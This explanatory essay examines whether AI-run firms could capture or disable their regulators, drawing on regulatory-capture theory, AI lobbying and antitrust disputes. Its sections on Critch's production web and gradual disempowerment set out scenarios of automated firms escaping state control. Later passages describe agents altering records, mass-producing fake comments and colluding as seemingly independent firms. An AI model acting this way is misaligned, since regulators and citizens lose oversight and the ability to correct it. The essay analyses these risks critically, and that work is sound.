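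## Could AI-run firms disable their own regulators?

An AI-run firm might get a government to weaken or drop the rules that limit it, and most of the ways of doing so are legal. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the firms it should control. Firms can capture a regulator by spending money on lobbying and elections, making the state depend on their services or taxes, or knowing more than the regulator does. Human-run industries have often succeeded at this and often failed. AI companies' lobbying today is only indirect evidence about AI-run firms, because humans lead those companies.

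### Why regulators come to serve industries

The economist Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them and benefit from it. The state can tax people and forbid them to do things, which no company can, so companies try to get the state to use these powers on their behalf.

One of Stigler's examples was the US limit on oil imports, which cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. That was about $25 per person, too little for most people to campaign about. The gains went to a much smaller number of oil companies, each with a great deal at stake. Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that voters have little reason to study such policies, while companies can reward politicians with campaign money and jobs.

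Stigler estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the oil industry just as well. But a cash subsidy would have attracted new refiners, who would have claimed a share. He concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to keep newcomers out. The US airline regulator, for instance, had not allowed any new major airlines since 1938.

A captured regulator can be strict, because an AI-run firm that already had a licence might lobby to make licences harder to get. Even useful rules can reduce competition. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays the economist Sam Peltzman's point that the costs of the 2010 US banking reforms drove many small banks out of business.

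Stigler's own evidence was thin. He found that states set stricter weight limits for trucks where trucks competed most with railways, and took this as a sign of the railways' influence. But Carrigan and Coglianese note that those states may have been more crowded, which makes heavy trucks more dangerous. Within a decade of his article, the United States had also begun to deregulate airlines and trucking, and had adopted environmental rules that industry opposed.

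Stigler also observed that politics favours small firms more than markets do. For example, the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest received 3.8%. A single giant firm might therefore have less political support than an industry with a company in every district.

### Lobbying and the 2026 midterms

In the earlier example, a $1 billion cap cost the owners of a firm with $10 billion about $1.1 billion a year, so they would gain by spending several hundred million dollars to defeat it. AI companies spend much less than that on lobbying. In federal disclosures for 2025, Meta reported about $26 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each.

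Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict state laws on AI, raised $125 million in 2025, largely from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger AI rules.

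The industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November 2026 midterms and pro-safety groups did well, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Transformer thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. But AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the result is weak evidence of how voters would treat a candidate who promised to cap AI-run firms. On the same day, opponents of California's billionaire tax won after spending $378 million.

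Companies can also gain influence through personal access. Axios' *How AI fractured the bipartisan anti-Big Tech alliance* (2025) quotes critics who blamed technology executives' closeness to the White House for the collapse of a left-right coalition that had wanted tougher antitrust enforcement. But officials may be wary of intervening simply because they think the AI market is competitive. In March 2026 the White House economic official Ryan Baasch said that enforcers should be wary of intervening because the country had at least five leading AI developers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Goldstein and Salib reach a similar view of competition in AI models, so an official could hold it without being captured by the industry.

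AI-run firms could legally lobby together. In *Noerr* (1961), railways had run a joint publicity campaign for laws that would hurt truckers. The Supreme Court held that competitors can jointly ask the government for such laws without violating the Sherman Act. Agents could make these campaigns cheaper, since they can read every bill and write to every legislator. But politicians often protect a company because its workers vote, and an AI-run firm would employ few people.

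### The production web

A firm that a country cannot do without has less need to lobby. The AI researcher Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, tells a story in which automated companies become too useful to restrain:

1. Companies adopt software that does the work of managers and engineers. Companies that keep humans in charge fall behind.
2. Automated companies in construction, materials, utilities and manufacturing trade mainly with one another, until together they can make everything they need. Critch calls this network the production web.
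3. Governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries relax their rules to attract them and grow rich. Stricter countries follow or lose importance.
4. The companies sell people very cheap goods, so it is hard to show in court that they do any harm.
5. People eventually ask their governments to shut the web down. Governments could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.
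6. The companies no longer need human customers, and they use up the farmland, water and air that people need to survive.

Critch tells several versions of the story, in which different companies and institutions automate first. He argues that competition would lead to the same outcome each time, so controlling or shutting down one company would not be enough.

The self-sufficient network is the least realistic part of the scenario. AI companies still depend on chips from one manufacturer in Taiwan and on human workers in every industry that supplies them. Countries could also close their markets, or their chip supply, to firms that moved somewhere with looser rules. Harm is hard to prove in US antitrust cases, which focus on consumers, but a government can impose a tax or a size cap without proving harm.

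The governments in Critch's story also wait until a total shutdown is the only option left. They could act earlier by capping the companies' growth or paying for alternative suppliers. And if each company's agents still did what its shareholders wanted, the shareholders could spend the profits on food and clean water. Boards might gradually give up control of their agents to keep up with faster rivals, but the story depends on nearly all of them doing so and continuing as conditions get worse.

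### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a similar loss of control that could happen even if no AI tried to seize power. It argues that states serve their citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because states need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army and police. AI could remove these needs one at a time.

Once machines do most of the work, most tax revenue comes from AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil, which have less reason to listen to their citizens. Automated police and soldiers replace people who might have refused an order, and surveillance makes protest easier to prevent. Politicians come to rely on AI to draft laws and even to tell them what the law is. Companies spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades,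 which makes them richer still. Elections continue but have less and less effect on what the government does.

They recommend progressive taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AI systems may own, but expect such measures to be "mostly" stopgaps. The more profit a rule prevents, the more a firm gains by evading it or getting it repealed. Taxes could make the problem worse because, like a public wealth fund, they would give the government a reason to protect AI-run firms and make citizens depend on the government for their income.

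The United States is still far from this position. In 2024 the federal government raised about 84% of its revenue from personal income and payroll taxes, and about 11% from taxes on company profits. The comparison with oil is also disputed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to hinder democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a longer period and found in 2011 that it does not. Norway was a stable democracy when it discovered oil and has remained one.

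The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts leave out opposition. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, each change reinforces the next, and society moves towards catastrophe without serious conflict. Jedlička thinks people would organise against AI well before then, perhaps because of what they expected it to do. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that people might notice the problem and still fail to stop it, because economic pressure would spread to politics and culture. Jedlička's objection makes a smooth decline less plausible, but it doesn't show that the opposition would win. Opposition would be much more likely to succeed while governments still needed people's taxes and labour.

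### Banks that were too big to fail

Large banks are the best-studied case of firms that governments could not afford to lose. In 1984, after US regulators rescued the bank Continental Illinois, a senior official indicated to Congress that the government would not let any of the eleven largest banks fail. In 2008 Congress authorised $700 billion to stabilise the financial system. Size also seems to have protected banks from prosecution. Attorney General Eric Holder told senators in 2013 that some banks had become so large that it was difficult to prosecute them, because criminal charges could damage the economy. (He later said that no bank was too big to prosecute.)

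Governments still regulated the largest banks after the crisis, making them hold more capital and write plans for their own orderly closure. The Fed capped Wells Fargo's assets for seven years even though the bank was too big to fail. The Fed could do this because a cap, unlike a closure, let existing customers keep their bank.

Closure plans have a weaker record. When Credit Suisse was close to collapse in 2023, the Swiss authorities set aside the plan for closing it and arranged for its rival UBS to buy it. The rescue left the country exposed to an even larger bank, with assets of about twice Switzerland's annual output.

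An AI-run firm could be harder to take over than a bank. Regulators can seize a failing bank on a Friday and reopen it on Monday with new managers and the same staff. In an AI-run firm the agents are the staff, and the regulator may distrust them. A law could require any AI-run firm operating a power grid or payment system to prove regularly that another supplier's agents could replace its own within days.

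### How far the US government depends on AI companies

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A dispute in February 2026 tested how much the government needed any one of these companies. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

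The government could threaten Anthropic because the government had other suppliers. Even so, Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Anthropic's models, which suggests they were not easy to replace. A judge temporarily blocked the ban in March.

Companies also claim that the whole country depends on them. A speaker quoted by PYMNTS said large technology companies present themselves as national champions in the AI race, which comes close to asking for an exemption from antitrust law. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division at the time rejected the argument. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports a more mixed message in April 2026 from Omeed Assefi, the division's acting head, who wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" but did not want companies to collude.

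### Knowing more than the regulator

Regulators get much of their information about companies from the companies themselves, and sometimes from employees who leak documents, as Frances Haugen did at Facebook in 2021. An AI-run firm would have few employees who could do this. Its agents might keep complete records, but a regulator would have to know which records to ask for and be able to tell whether anyone had altered them.

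Firms can also mislead regulators about what the public wants. In 2017 the US communications regulator invited comments on its plan to repeal rules that made internet providers treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them, and a college student who opposed the repeal had filed 7.7 million more using simple software. AI agents could write fake comments that are much harder to detect.

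AI-run firms may also be good at changing people's minds. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with AI models. Training the models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive but also made their claims less accurate. An official who hears from opposing lawyers and experts should be harder to mislead than a volunteer in a single conversation.

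Governments can reduce their disadvantage by testing AI systems themselves. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Regulators could also use AI from several competing suppliers to check a firm's reports, so that they would not have to rely on the firm's own agents for advice about it.

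### The dispute over an antitrust exemption

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI companies to slow development together, and for an antitrust exemption to allow it. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports his reason was that within as little as six months, AI agents could become able to shut down the internet and cause billions of dollars in damage. A company that slowed down alone would fall behind, but competitors who agree to delay their products risk breaking section 1 of the Sherman Act.

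Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, responded within days. Speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic, he said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at once. He thought the regulations would protect established companies from new rivals. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration has dismissed the request as digging a moat, and that companies had approached both Congress and regulators. From the left, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

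These critics are making Stigler's argument, and it fits part of the proposal. An agreement among today's leading companies could let them decide how fast everyone moves, and additional rules could keep newcomers out. But the risk Amodei describes could also be real, and a company that believed in it would make the same request.

Many antitrust specialists think the companies can cooperate on safety without an exemption. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found that most respondents opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. The Justice Department can already issue a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a company's plan. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the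 debate suggests.

That leeway probably covers sharing research on dangerous flaws or agreeing on how to test for them. It is much less likely to cover an agreement to stop building better models. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. One of the Chamber's experts cites this case to argue that agencies should not weigh safety against lost competition. Congress could avoid the problem by ordering every developer to wait, because the companies would then be obeying a law instead of making an agreement. Amodei's November proposal for a compulsory wait takes this approach.

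By early December the companies, some of the most valuable in the world, had not obtained their exemption, and officials had publicly rebuffed them. This counts against the idea that AI companies already control their regulators, but it is weak evidence because the refusal also suits any company that would rather not slow down.

### What governments can still do

Stigler called the power to coerce the one resource the state does not share "with even the mightiest of its citizens". Governments have used it against very large technology companies. In November 2020 the Chinese authorities halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. The sale would have raised at least $34 billion, a record at the time. Five months later the authorities fined Ant's affiliate Alibaba $2.8 billion. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two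 best models.

China's government does not have to win elections, and neither country was trying to stop a firm from growing. An elected government that tried to do so would have to accept some harm to the public, and Crane doubts that voters would give up cheap goods and new medicines to restrain a giant firm. The harm would be smaller if the government made sure that no firm was the only supplier of anything essential.

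Rival firms can also be useful allies for a regulator. Railways and truckers spent decades lobbying against each other, and AI companies now fund opposing campaign groups. AI-run firms would probably do the same if each worked for its own owners. But if the firms were run by copies of one agent that shared a goal, they would have no reason to oppose each other, and they might present lawmakers with what looked like the independent opinions of a hundred companies.

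A firm can sometimes escape a rule without defeating it in the legislature. In 2025, the Treasury exempted every American company from a 2021 law on company ownership, though Congress never repealed the law.
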